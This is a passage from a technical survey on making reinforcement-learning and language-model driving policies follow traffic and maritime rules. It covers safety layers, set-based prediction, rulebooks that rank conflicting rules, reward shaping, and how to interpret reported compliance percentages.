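*Set-based prediction* computes every position another road user could reach, given limits on speed and acceleration, without using probabilities. It then enlarges the result by the size of the vehicle. An action is allowed if the ego vehicle's path stays clear of these areas at every moment.

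Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s, 30 m behind a car traveling at 25 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the car ahead can accelerate at 4 m/s². Over the next two seconds, that car will cover between 34 and 58 m. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed, it covers 60 m, which leaves a gap of at least 4 m. A check that covers only the next two seconds would therefore approve the action. But in the worst case, the ego vehicle is then traveling at 30 m/s, 4 m behind a car traveling at 9 m/s, and braking can no longer prevent a crash.

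The layer must therefore also check that the ego vehicle can stay safe after the action. Wang and Althoff call a state *invariably safe* if the vehicle can avoid collisions from there for an unlimited time. In practice, the layer can attach an emergency plan to each action. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed for 0.4 seconds and then brakes fully, it stops after 68.3 m. If the car ahead starts braking now, it stops 69.1 m from the ego vehicle's current position, so the action passes the check with 0.8 m to spare.

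If the car ahead keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to 28 m during those 0.4 seconds. Keeping speed for another 0.4 seconds would now fail the check, so the ego vehicle has to slow down. If no new action passes, the vehicle carries out the emergency plan it verified one step earlier, so a vehicle that starts with a verified plan always has one.

For a single car ahead, this check amounts to the safe-distance rule, with the time between decisions replacing the reaction time. Sets are more useful where that rule does not help, such as with crossing traffic or a neighboring car that may change lanes.

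Sets that include every physically possible movement of other road users can quickly cover the whole road. Wang and Althoff therefore leave out movements that would break traffic rules, such as driving into oncoming traffic. This gives the ego vehicle room to drive, but the guarantee then depends on other road users obeying those rules.

### Collision rules for ships

The fullest demonstration of a safety layer that enforces legal rules is for ships, not cars. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) used the international collision regulations, which Müller and colleagues later used for their falsification-driven training.

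Under these rules, a ship that doesn't have to give way must hold its course and speed. Krasowski and Althoff treat two ships as being on a collision course if they would collide within seven minutes at their present course and speed. In shortened form, with times in seconds, their rule for a ship that must give way in a crossing is

$$G\Big(\text{crossing persists} \rightarrow \big(F_{[0,130]}\,\text{evasive turn} \wedge F_{[60,200]}\,\neg\text{collision course}\big)\Big)$$

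If the encounter will last at least a minute, the ship must make an evasive turn within 130 seconds and be off the collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds from now. The turn must be to the right and large enough (again at least 20°) for the other crew to recognize it.

A *statechart*, a diagram of states and the conditions for moving between them, keeps track of which rule applies. It works much like a reward machine, but determines the permitted actions instead of the reward:

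| Situation | Actions the agent may choose |
|---|---|
| No collision course | Any ordinary action |
| The other ship must give way | Keep course and speed |
| The ego vessel must give way | Turns verified by a search |
| Emergency | The emergency maneuver |

The emergency rule has the highest priority and the duty to hold course has the lowest. Krasowski and Althoff proved that two ships can be in only one type of encounter at a time and that the statechart applies the rules in this order of priority.

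When the ego vessel must give way, the layer searches for turns that comply. It starts with actions that change the course by at least 20° within 40 seconds. For example, a turn of 0.012 radians per second qualifies because it changes the course by about 27° in that time. The layer then checks whether the ships' paths stay apart and whether the collision course has ended, assuming the other ship holds its course and speed. To leave a margin, it treats the other ship as larger than it is.

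If no turn passes verification, the layer extends each one by another 40 seconds, in which the ego vessel either keeps turning or goes straight at the same or a higher speed. It repeats this for up to 200 seconds. The agent can choose any first action that leads to a verified maneuver, but must then stay within the maneuvers the search has found until the encounter ends.

All of this assumes that the other ship also obeys the rules, so the layer uses set-based prediction to cover the case in which it doesn't. It computes everywhere the other ship could be during the next three minutes, assuming a top speed of 10 m/s and an acceleration of at most 0.045 m/s² in any direction. Even this small acceleration can put the ship about 730 m from where its present course would take it. If the ego vessel's current course runs into the predicted area, the statechart switches to emergency mode.

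An emergency controller then takes over. It normally steers behind the other ship. If the other ship is approaching almost head-on, this maneuver would make matters worse, so the controller first turns by 90°. If the other ship is coming from behind and a short burst of speed would be enough to get clear, the controller accelerates instead.

Krasowski and Althoff could not verify these emergency maneuvers. The regulations require a ship to minimize the risk of collision but don't define this formally, so they had no formal requirement to check the maneuvers against. The proof therefore covers compliance with the formalized rules but not the absence of collisions, which was only observed in experiments.

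### What the mask cost

Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 random encounters between a container ship and one other vessel, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. They also tested on 49 critical encounters from a month of recorded traffic off the US coast. They trained three kinds of agent, each ten times with different random seeds. The baseline agent's reward covered reaching the goal, speed, staying near the direct route and avoiding collisions. The rule-reward agent was also penalized depending on the other ship's distance, direction and speed of approach. The masked agent had the same reward terms plus the safety layer.

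The table gives the average results. In the rows marked "mask added later", the agent trained without the mask but had to use it during the test.

| Agent | Goal reached, constructed | Violations per voyage, constructed | Collisions, constructed | Goal reached, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 2.65 | 3.13% | 83.1% |
| Rule reward | 90.7% | 2.24 | 2.85% | 84.7% |
| Trained with the mask | 86.3% | 0 | 0% | 78.2% |
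| Baseline, mask added later | 44.0% | 0 | 0% | 78.3% |
| Rule reward, mask added later | 47.6% | 0 | 0% | 82.4% |

In the constructed encounters, the masked agent reached its goal only 4.4 percentage points less often than the rule-reward agent, and its voyages lasted 19% longer. It committed no violations and had no collisions during training, while the collision rate for the other two agents stayed at around 5% throughout.

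The violation count mixes two measures. A ship that should hold its course gets one violation for every 10-second time step in which it doesn't, whereas a missing evasive maneuver counts once per encounter. A figure of 2.24 could therefore mean a single lapse of about 20 seconds. The rule reward was a general penalty for risky proximity and didn't use the temporal-logic formulas, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent would do if its reward came from the same formulas as the mask.

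Adding the mask after training lowered the goal-reaching rate by about 43 percentage points in the constructed encounters. Krasowski and Althoff think the likely reason is *distribution shift*, where the agent ends up in states that were rare or absent in training. An agent trained without the mask learns to sail more or less directly to its goal. If the mask then forces it into a wide turn, it has to find its way back from an unfamiliar position and heading. With the mask added, the rule-reward agent's voyages lasted 702 seconds on average, out of an allowed 1,700. That average is too short for every failure to have been a timeout, so some ships must have stopped or left the permitted area.

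The agent trained with the mask had performed such recoveries during training. It also got into fewer emergencies, and the emergency controller was active for 6% of the time steps, compared with 10% for the other two.

On recorded traffic, adding the mask after training lowered the baseline agent's goal-reaching rate by about 5 percentage points and the rule-reward agent's by about 2. Encounters between ships were less dangerous in this traffic, and the emergency controller was active only 2–3% of the time. The difference in goal-reaching between the agents that used the mask was not statistically significant. Training with the mask thus seems to matter most when the mask intervenes often, which it probably would in dense road traffic.

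### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee for ships depends on several assumptions that would be harder to satisfy on a road.

There are only two ships, partly because maritime law doesn't settle conflicts among three. A car would have to check each action against every nearby road user, and a swerve that avoids one may lead into the path of another. The ships are also on the open sea, with no signs, marked traffic lanes or fixed obstacles.

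The ego vessel receives the other ship's exact position, speed and heading, but a car's sensors measure distances with some error and can't detect a child behind a parked van. A safety layer for roads would have to enlarge every predicted area by the measurement error and assume that someone might emerge from each blind spot, and both changes would leave fewer permitted actions.

The guarantee assumes that the other ship stays within set limits on speed and acceleration. If the ship can go faster than assumed, the emergency check may come too late. Cars can brake at 9 m/s², which is 200 times the acceleration assumed for the ship, so the area they could reach grows within seconds instead of minutes. Limits that cover every car would make the layer very cautious, while tighter limits would leave some real behavior outside the guarantee.

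The agent chooses from seven accelerations combined with seven turning rates, and holds an evasive turn for at least 40 seconds, but a car has to correct its steering many times a second. For a car, the layer could mask a short list of decisions such as "change lane" and leave the details to a planner, but it would then also have to verify the planner's path. It could instead use projection on continuous actions.

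Each scenario begins before any encounter rule applies, so the ego vessel never starts out violating one. On a road, however, the safe-distance rule applies whenever there is a car ahead, and another driver can cut in at any moment.

The proof also assumes that the search finds a compliant maneuver. The search found one in every test, but Krasowski and Althoff chose the time limits by hand and left it to future work to prove that a compliant maneuver always exists.

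### Safety layers on the road

Most safety layers for cars enforce only collision avoidance. Krasowski's dissertation includes one for changing lanes on highways and one for urban driving. Both use verified sets and appear in the part on collision avoidance, separate from the work on temporal-logic rules. Wang and Althoff extended the approach to continuous actions by projecting the policy's intended trajectory onto the closest safe one. They report that this didn't impair the policy's performance on recorded highway traffic. Their layer also keeps the vehicle within the road boundaries, which it treats as obstacles. The calculation uses traffic law mainly to make assumptions about what other drivers will do, so the ego vehicle could pass every check while speeding or overtaking on the wrong side.

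*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2023) uses a simpler mask written in the logic-programming language Prolog. The mask divides the area around the ego vehicle into eight sections and permits a lane change only if the lane exists and the sections on that side are empty. A separate controller brakes for the car ahead and keeps to the speed limit, which is the only traffic rule in the system. The mask itself enforces only collision avoidance and staying on the road. It checks only the current positions of vehicles, so a fast car approaching from beyond the sensor's range wouldn't block a lane change.

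Sharifi and colleagues trained one agent with the mask and one without, using highD recordings, then tested both without it. The agent trained with the mask collided in 2 of 50 drives, and the other in 14. With traffic running in the opposite direction, the gap in collisions was small (3 against 5), but the agent trained without the mask left the road 33 times and the other never did. An agent can apparently keep some of the habits it learned with a mask after the mask is removed, although it loses any guarantee. The recorded cars couldn't react to the ego vehicle, and Sharifi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions of the agent trained with the mask to this.

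The 2026 highway system by Yan and colleagues supplements its memoryless reward machine with a table of permitted actions. The table covers all 16 combinations of safe and unsafe distances to four vehicles: the ones ahead and behind in the ego vehicle's lane and in the next lane. For example, if only the distance to the vehicle ahead in its own lane is unsafe, the ego vehicle may slow down or change lanes but may not accelerate or keep its speed.

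Eleven neural networks work with this table. One chooses among all four actions. If the table forbids its choice, a network trained without that action chooses next, and if the table forbids that choice too, a network with only the remaining two actions chooses. The table enforces safe distances, which the law also requires, but no other traffic rules. But when all four distances are too short, the only action the table classes as safe is keeping the current speed, which does nothing to restore the legal distance to the car ahead.

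In ordinary simulated traffic, the system had no collisions. When neighboring cars sometimes forced their way into its lane, it collided in 13.4% of multi-lane drives. A table based on present distances and speeds can't anticipate such a move, but set-based prediction could account for it. The traffic was also very slow for a highway, with the other cars starting at 18–22 km/h and the ego vehicle having a top speed of 36 km/h.

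### Checking a language model's decisions

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) checks for both collisions and violations of traffic law. Its policy is a language model, mainly GPT-4o, but the safety layer would work much the same with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The model reads a description of the traffic, then proposes and ranks three combinations of actions, such as "accelerate" with "change to the right lane". Software turns each combination into a temporal-logic formula and adds three German traffic rules, which require drivers to keep a safe distance, avoid braking abruptly without reason and obey the speed limit.

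The layer then computes which states the ego vehicle could reach while satisfying the whole formula and avoiding other vehicles. The proposal passes if at least one such state exists at every step up to the planning horizon. The vehicle carries out the first proposal that passes, or an emergency plan if none does.

This calculation uses a simplified vehicle model that can do everything a real car can do and more. Overestimating the ego vehicle's abilities makes the check more lenient, whereas overestimating those of other vehicles makes it stricter. A proposal may pass even though a real car couldn't carry it out. A planner still has to find a trajectory that a real car can follow, and the vehicle needs its emergency plan in case there is none.

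SanDRA can check for collisions against everything other vehicles might do in the next 1.6 seconds, but it checks compliance with traffic rules against only their most likely movements. For the rule checks in the highway simulation, it assumed that other vehicles kept a constant speed. Its guarantee against collisions is therefore stronger than its guarantee of compliance with traffic rules.

Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model drives without formal checks. The table shows the results in the hardest of three traffic settings, with 30 runs of 30 decision steps each:

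| System | Runs without a collision | Steps with all three rules kept | Distance traveled | Steps spent in emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, all movements, no traffic rules | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, likely movements, traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all movements, traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

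Checking only for collisions prevented every crash, but the vehicle still broke at least one rule about half the time. It often avoided danger by braking hard, so it followed the rule against abrupt braking in only 14.3 of 30 steps. Checking the traffic rules against likely movements raised compliance to about 20 steps, but one run still ended in a crash.

Even the full system broke a rule in about a third of the steps, partly because many runs began with the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead, so it had to start with emergency braking. The compliance figures may also be slightly too low. In the lightest traffic, the full system kept the safe distance in 28.4 steps, avoided unjustified braking in 25.3 and never exceeded the speed limit, so at least 23.7 steps must have been free of violations. The reported figure is 20.8.

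The checks took 0.03 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer and a much smaller model took 0.7 seconds, both longer than the 0.2 seconds between the simulated vehicle's decisions. Checking all 12 combinations of actions was faster than waiting for either model, so a fast learned policy could choose from the complete list of permitted actions.

In one urban scenario, Lin and colleagues told the model to "drive faster" as the ego vehicle approached a junction at 7.7 m/s. The model's first two proposals involved moving to the right lane, and both failed because they would have caused a collision. The third, to slow down and stay in the lane, passed the collision check but failed once the traffic rules were added. The ego vehicle was so close to the car ahead that it could restore a safe distance only by braking abruptly, which another rule forbade. With no permitted action left,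 SanDRA fell back on its emergency plan and brought the vehicle to a stop.

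## Ranking rules that conflict

Suppose a broken-down van blocks the ego vehicle's lane on a two-lane road, and the only way past is over a solid center line. If the ego vehicle must never hit anything, cross a solid line or leave the road, it can obey all three rules only by waiting until somebody tows the van away. A safety layer that enforces every rule would make it wait. A policy trained with penalties might drive around the van, but only if the penalty for crossing the line is low enough, and the same low penalty would then apply when nothing blocks the lane.

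A rulebook handles such conflicts by specifying which rules take priority over others. This ranking does not determine whether the law permits or excuses the crossing.

### How a rulebook compares trajectories

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, for the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook has a violation measure, which gives every possible outcome a number, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, the measure might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that braking still reduces the violation when the car can no longer avoid a collision.

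A rulebook also has an order of priority. One rule may outrank another, two rules may share a rank, or the order may leave them unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' > r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

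Here $r(x)$ is the violation of rule $r$ in outcome $x$, and $r' > r$ means that $r'$ outranks $r$.

The table shows three trajectories from an example by Censi and colleagues, in which a stationary obstacle partly blocks the lane. A 1 means the trajectory violates the rule.

| Trajectory | Don't get stuck | Stay in the lane | Keep clear of the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
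| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line and pass with room to spare | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the rule against getting stuck outranks the other two, which are not ranked against each other. Squeezing past is better than stopping because it avoids getting stuck and does no worse on the other rules. Crossing the line is also better than stopping, even though it does worse on lane keeping, because the rule against getting stuck has priority. Squeezing past and crossing the line can't be compared, because both avoid getting stuck and each violates a rule that the other follows.

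Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because they leave developers free to decide details that the specification doesn't need to settle. Someone must eventually fill them, though, because the vehicle still has to act. The vehicle crosses the line if clearance outranks lane keeping, but stays in its lane and passes with less clearance if the order is reversed. Censi and colleagues tried both orders in the planner of nuTonomy's test platform, a Renault Zoe, and it planned the corresponding paths.

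They also proved that a developer can make three kinds of change without reversing any preference already in the rulebook: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one measure (for instance a weighted sum), and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore publish an incomplete rulebook and let manufacturers complete it. Adding a rule near the top is riskier because it can overturn preferences that depended on the rules below it.

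### Weights against strict priority

If every rule has its own rank, the rulebook applies *strict priority*, also called lexicographic order because it works like alphabetical order. Of two trajectories, the one that violates the top rule less ranks higher. If they violate it equally, the next rule is used to compare them, and so on. A weighted sum instead adds up all the violations, so large enough violations of minor rules can outweigh a violation of a major one.

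For example, suppose an ego vehicle is going too fast to stop and must either hit an obstacle or cross a double solid line. The penalty is 100 points for a collision and 1 point for each tenth of a second over the line. If the obstacle is so long that the vehicle must stay over the line for 12 seconds, the penalty for crossing is 120 points, so the collision has the better weighted sum. If avoiding collisions has strict priority, the vehicle crosses the line no matter how long it must stay there.

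Raising the collision weight to 1,000 leaves the same problem for crossings longer than 100 seconds. But if the planner looks only 3 seconds ahead, the lane penalty cannot exceed 30 points, so even the original weight of 100 always prioritizes avoiding collisions. Weights can therefore reproduce a strict order if the designer knows the largest possible total penalty for the lower-ranked rules and the smallest difference that counts on the higher-ranked rule.

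Strict priority has the opposite weakness, because a tiny improvement on a high-ranked rule outweighs any difference on the rules below it. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one trajectory violates the higher rule by 3.005 and the lower by 100, while another violates them by 3.006 and 2. Strict priority chooses the first because of the 0.001 difference on the higher rule, which would be one millimeter if that rule were about following distance in meters.

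Halder and colleagues address this by sorting violations into bands and treating all violations within a band as equal. They suggest that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is clearly worse. With bands one meter wide, shortfalls of 3.005 and 3.006 m are equal, so the lower-ranked rule decides in favor of the second trajectory. Shortfalls of 2.999 and 3.001 m would still fall into different bands, so bands make the problem rarer but don't eliminate it.

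The weakness matters more when outcomes are uncertain, since almost any two trajectories differ slightly in their risk of a collision. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, addresses this by giving each rule a threshold γ for acceptable risk:

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\big(\rho(\tau) - \gamma,\; 0\big)$$

Here ρ(τ) is the risk that trajectory τ violates the rule. The designer can define it as the average violation, the worst case or the average over the worst few percent of cases. The calculation also accounts for how other people respond to the ego vehicle. For example, a pedestrian is more likely to step onto a crosswalk if the vehicle slows down.

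Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80, so either speed might increase the risk of an accident. Suppose the risk of a collision is 2 in a million at 65 mph and 1.9 in a million at 80. If avoiding collisions strictly outranks the speed limit, the ego vehicle should drive at 80. But if risks below a threshold of 5 in a million count as zero, the two speeds are equally safe under the collision rule, and the ego vehicle should drive at 65 to obey the limit. The correct speed therefore depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose.

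### A planner that follows a strict order

Halder and colleagues built a motion planner that minimizes rule violations in strict order of priority. Each time it plans, it samples many trajectories, scores them and concentrates the next round of samples around the better ones. The planner does not learn from experience.

The planner combines the bands into a single score, using multipliers large enough to preserve their order. In one example, a broken-down car blocks the lane. Avoiding collisions comes first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. Lane violations have levels from 0 to 3, and lack of progress has levels from 0 to 6. The multiplier for lack of progress is 4, which exceeds the highest lane score of 3. The multiplier for a collision is 32, which exceeds the highest possible total for the other two, 6 × 4 + 3 = 27.

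| Trajectory | Collision (× 32) | Lack of progress (× 4) | Lane violation (× 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, slightly more progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane, little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The second and third rows show a side effect of the bands. The third trajectory makes slightly more progress than the second, so strict priority without bands would rank it higher. With bands, both get the same progress score, and the second ranks higher because its lane violation is smaller.

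Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 rules on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for testing motion planners. The usual method for strict priority optimizes one rule at a time, without doing worse on any higher-priority rule. It failed to find a solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the rest, the usual method and the single score produced almost equally good trajectories, but the usual method took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the single score. Since the planner replans after every 0.2 seconds of simulated driving, it would need to be about twice as fast to keep up in real traffic.

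The 12-rule order differs from the one in the example. It ranks lane keeping sixth, keeping up with the flow of traffic tenth and staying on schedule last. This order works at a busy junction, but on the road blocked by the broken-down car it would make any departure from the lane worse than any delay, so the ego vehicle would wait behind the car indefinitely.

Because the planner breaks rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automatic verification system approve any rule-breaking maneuver before the vehicle performs it. Without approval, the vehicle would perform a fail-safe maneuver that at least avoids a collision.

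### Turning an order into a reward

A reinforcement learning agent also needs a single number as its reward, but multipliers like these work poorly for it. With Halder and colleagues' 12 rules, the multiplier for a collision is 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵ times the multiplier for the lowest rule. A planner can compare such numbers exactly, but a neural network typically calculates with about seven significant digits, so rounding would erase the effect of the lower rules.

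*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) proposed a reward that avoids such extreme weights. Its first version was titled *From STL Rulebooks to Rewards* and listed Aguilar as lead author. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory and tested the method on more tasks.

The method sorts requirements into three classes. Safety comes first, then the target (what the agent is supposed to achieve), then comfort. Each requirement φ gets a score $r$ between 0 and 1 in the current state $s$, where 1 means that the state satisfies it. The method multiplies each score by the scores of all higher-ranked requirements and adds up the results:

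$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi} \Big(\prod_{\varphi' > \varphi} r(\varphi', s)\Big)\, r(\varphi, s)$$

In their driving task, a car has to complete a lap without hitting the walls. The five comfort requirements cover staying near the center of the track, minimum and maximum speed, gentle steering and smooth control. Suppose the car is safe, has finished half the lap and scores 0.8 on every comfort requirement. Safety contributes 1, the target 0.5, and comfort 5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2, for a total of 3.5. If the car hits a wall, the safety score drops to 0. The other terms are multiplied by it, so they drop to 0 too, and comfort can't make up for a crash.

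The multiplication also gives comfort more weight as the lap goes on. After a tenth of the lap, the same driving would earn only 0.4 for comfort. This changing weight may be acceptable for smooth steering, but it would be odd for a traffic rule, because a solid line matters as much at the start of a journey as at the end.

At each step, the agent receives the change in Ψ in addition to a basic reward for reaching the target. Berducci and colleagues prove that, without discounting, this addition doesn't change which policy is best. It speeds up learning by giving the agent frequent feedback.

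For a traffic rule, this property is a drawback. Suppose crossing a line lowers Ψ by 0.5. The agent loses 0.5 points when it crosses but gains about as much when it returns, so the net penalty is almost zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the agent returns 30 steps later, the gain is worth only 0.37 at the time of crossing, which leaves a net penalty of 0.13. A designer who wants the final policy to respect a lower-ranked rule would also need to put that rule into the basic reward.

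Berducci and colleagues compared their method with several other rewards on eight simulated tasks, including two driving tasks. One of these rewards was a sum that weighted safety at 1, the target at 0.5 and comfort at 0.25, and another weighted all requirements equally. Both sums did well on some tasks but poorly on harder ones, such as making a two-legged robot walk. Berducci and colleagues' method was within 5% of the best reward on every task. Including the comfort requirements also made the trained policies more comfortable, even though the proof implies that these requirements do not change which policy is ideal.

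The trained policies also drove physical one-tenth-scale cars around a track. Each task had at most about seven requirements, none of which came from traffic law.

### Learning to pass a blocked lane

In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024), Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues trained an agent on blocked lanes. They created 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with an object blocking the lane somewhere along an 80-meter route. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line, but the researchers treat a blocked lane as an exception.

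The agent received a small top-down image of the road showing the obstacle and the planned route. In the main version, it chose how far to move sideways, and software converted this distance into a trajectory for a controller to follow. Speed and duration were fixed. Training began with 3,000 steps of ordinary driving and continued with the blocked lanes.

Three rules required the agent to avoid collisions, stay in its lane and stay on the road. In temporal logic, each was a simple "always" formula. The rule part of the reward was

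$$r_{\text{rules}} = c_1\, r_{\text{collision}} + \rho\, \ell\, \big(c_2\, r_{\text{lane}} + r_{\text{road}}\big)$$

Each $r$ on the right is −1 if any point on the planned trajectory breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The distance covered in the step is ℓ, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are tuning constants. The factor ρ is normally 1, but drops to 0.1 as the vehicle approaches an obstacle. The penalty for leaving the lane or the road is then a tenth of its usual size, while the collision penalty stays the same.

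Bogdoll and colleagues call this a rulebook, but it is a weighted sum whose weights change with the situation. The total penalty for a long enough stretch outside the lane could still exceed the penalty for a collision. Unlike a fixed weighted sum, it can penalize leaving the lane lightly beside an obstacle and heavily elsewhere.

The agent also earned 60 points for finishing in the right lane and 10 for covering the distance but finishing in the wrong lane. If ℓ is in meters and $c_2$ is 1, the agent loses 20 points for driving 20 m in the oncoming lane under the full penalty and 2 under the reduced one, so passing the obstacle is worthwhile either way. The reduced penalty may help mainly at the start of training, when the agent is penalized for leaving its lane but rarely completes the maneuver to earn the 60 points.

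Bogdoll and colleagues tested the effect of the rulebook and of trajectory output separately:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct steering and acceleration, fixed penalties | Scenarios too difficult |
| Direct steering and acceleration, rulebook | No clear effect |
| Trajectory output, fixed penalties | Consistently better |
| Trajectory output, rulebook | Best, but success below 100% |

The researchers tested the first two versions with two learning algorithms and the last two only with the stronger one, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment. Trajectory output was decisive, and the rulebook improved results only when combined with it. These comparisons come from curves recorded during training. The paper shows rule compliance for a few individual drives but gives no overall compliance rate for any of the three rules.

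Most failures happened because the vehicle returned to its lane too early. The reward may encourage this, since it deducts points for every meter outside the lane, even at the reduced rate.

The simulator, not the agent, determined when the exception applied, using the obstacle's exact position to switch the penalty. After training, the policy apparently had to choose its path from the image alone, but all 1,000 scenarios had a blocked lane. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the policy could tell a broken-down van from a van waiting at a red light, which it should not overtake across a solid line. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator's information with a separate module that recognizes such situations. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Qin (2023) adds that the method has limits at higher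 speeds and with larger rulebooks.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes rulebooks as an alternative to weighted sums in driving rewards. *GENESIS-RL* (2024) uses a rulebook in reverse, rewarding a learning agent for creating situations in which the system under test violates the rules. This finds weaknesses, much like the search for difficult encounters between ships, but doesn't itself teach a vehicle which rule to break.

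### Who sets the order

So far, researchers have mostly ranked the rules themselves, as Huang and colleagues did for their three interstate rules. Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations, based on informed public debate, should set the most important priorities, those concerning safety and liability, instead of engineers. They would leave the rest to manufacturers. They consider human safety the only undisputed top priority.

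nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. Ranking 200 rules individually means comparing up to 19,900 pairs. They propose sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which leaves about 66 pairs of groups to compare, plus any conflicts within a group.

In one of their experiments, they gave the planner false input showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly toward the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle was travelling at 9.5 m/s with limited braking, so it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When collisions that would be the ego vehicle's fault ranked above the others, it stayed in its lane and hit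 the vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The second ranking leads to a faster impact but less blame, and people outside the company might reasonably want to decide on that tradeoff themselves.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes two real driving incidents that raise similar questions. A Waymo vehicle swerved into the next lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it, and a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Chang and colleagues interpret the second case as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Most people would probably accept leaving a lane to avoid hitting someone, but question doing so for comfort. The Tesla's maneuver alone doesn't prove that its software ranked the rules this way, because a deep puddle can also be dangerous.

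One way to test a proposed rulebook is to ask people which of several trajectories they prefer and check whether the rulebook ranks them the same way. Chang and colleagues did this with a public dataset of human preferences. They formalized 19 driving objectives, including avoiding collisions, keeping clear of pedestrians and staying near the center of the lane, and arranged them in rulebooks that can vary with the driving situation. They report that both the objectives and the rulebooks agree well with human judgments.

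How well a rulebook agrees with people depends on how it measures violations as well as how it orders the rules. By default, Chang and colleagues score the distance to other vehicles by the worst shortfall on a trajectory, but they also offer a version that adds up all the shortfalls. The two measures can rank the same trajectories differently, so a rulebook could disagree with people because its order is wrong or because it measures a violation differently than they do.

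Comparisons could also test whether strict priority is the right model. Suppose people prefer crossing a line by 10 cm to passing very close to a parked car, but prefer the close pass to driving fully in the oncoming lane. No strict order of the clearance and lane-keeping rules fits both preferences, but a weighted sum could, and so could separate rules for small and large lane violations.

Preferences also can't replace the law, because people who dislike waiting may approve of a trajectory that a court would not. Passengers may also judge a trajectory differently from a cyclist the car passes. Learning the order from recorded driving, which Censi and colleagues suggest for some priorities, has the same problem. Many drivers follow too closely, so an order learned from them could rank progress above a safe distance. Censi and colleagues would keep the safety rules at the top regardless of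 the data, which reduces this risk, but people would still have to choose those rules.

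## Judging a reported compliance figure

Studies of rule-following policies often sum up their results in one percentage, whether the rules enter through a reward, a safety layer or a rulebook. To find out what such a figure means, a reader can ask six questions, in this order:

1. Which rules does it cover?
2. Does it count trips, time steps or occasions on which a rule applied?
3. Which formula decided what was a violation, and did the policy train on that formula?
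4. In which situations did the researchers test the policy, and in how many?
5. How did the policy and the checker get their information about the scene?
6. How much progress did the vehicle give up?

The set of rules is usually small. The survey by Li and colleagues notes that most research on reinforcement learning for motion planning deals with specific driving tasks, such as car following.

### What the percentage counts

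Before reinforcement learning, Dagda and colleagues' model passed 92.9% of checks overall but broke the yielding rule in every frame where it applied. The overall figure could still be high because the yielding rule seldom applied.

The paper doesn't say how many checks each rule contributed, but the pass rates allow an estimate. After training with the best algorithm, the model broke only the following-distance rule. It did so in 10.1% of the frames where the rule applied, and the overall violation rate was 2.4%. Following distance must therefore account for about 24% of all checks. The same arithmetic for the starting model gives about 1% for yielding and leaves 75% for speed. Per 1,000 checks, that makes:

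| Rule | Checks | Failed before | Failed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable speed | 751 | 30 | 0 |
| Following distance | 238 | 30 | 24 |
| Yielding | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 71 | 24 |

This assumes that the overall rate counts each applicable check once. The share of checks that test yielding is uncertain because the pass rate varied between training runs. But it can't be much above 7%, because the model failed every yielding check and only 7.1% of all checks.

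If each rule had counted equally, the average would have been 61% before and 97% after. That average is also flawed, because one more failure among the 11 yielding checks would lower it by three percentage points. It is better to report each rule separately, with the number of times it applied.

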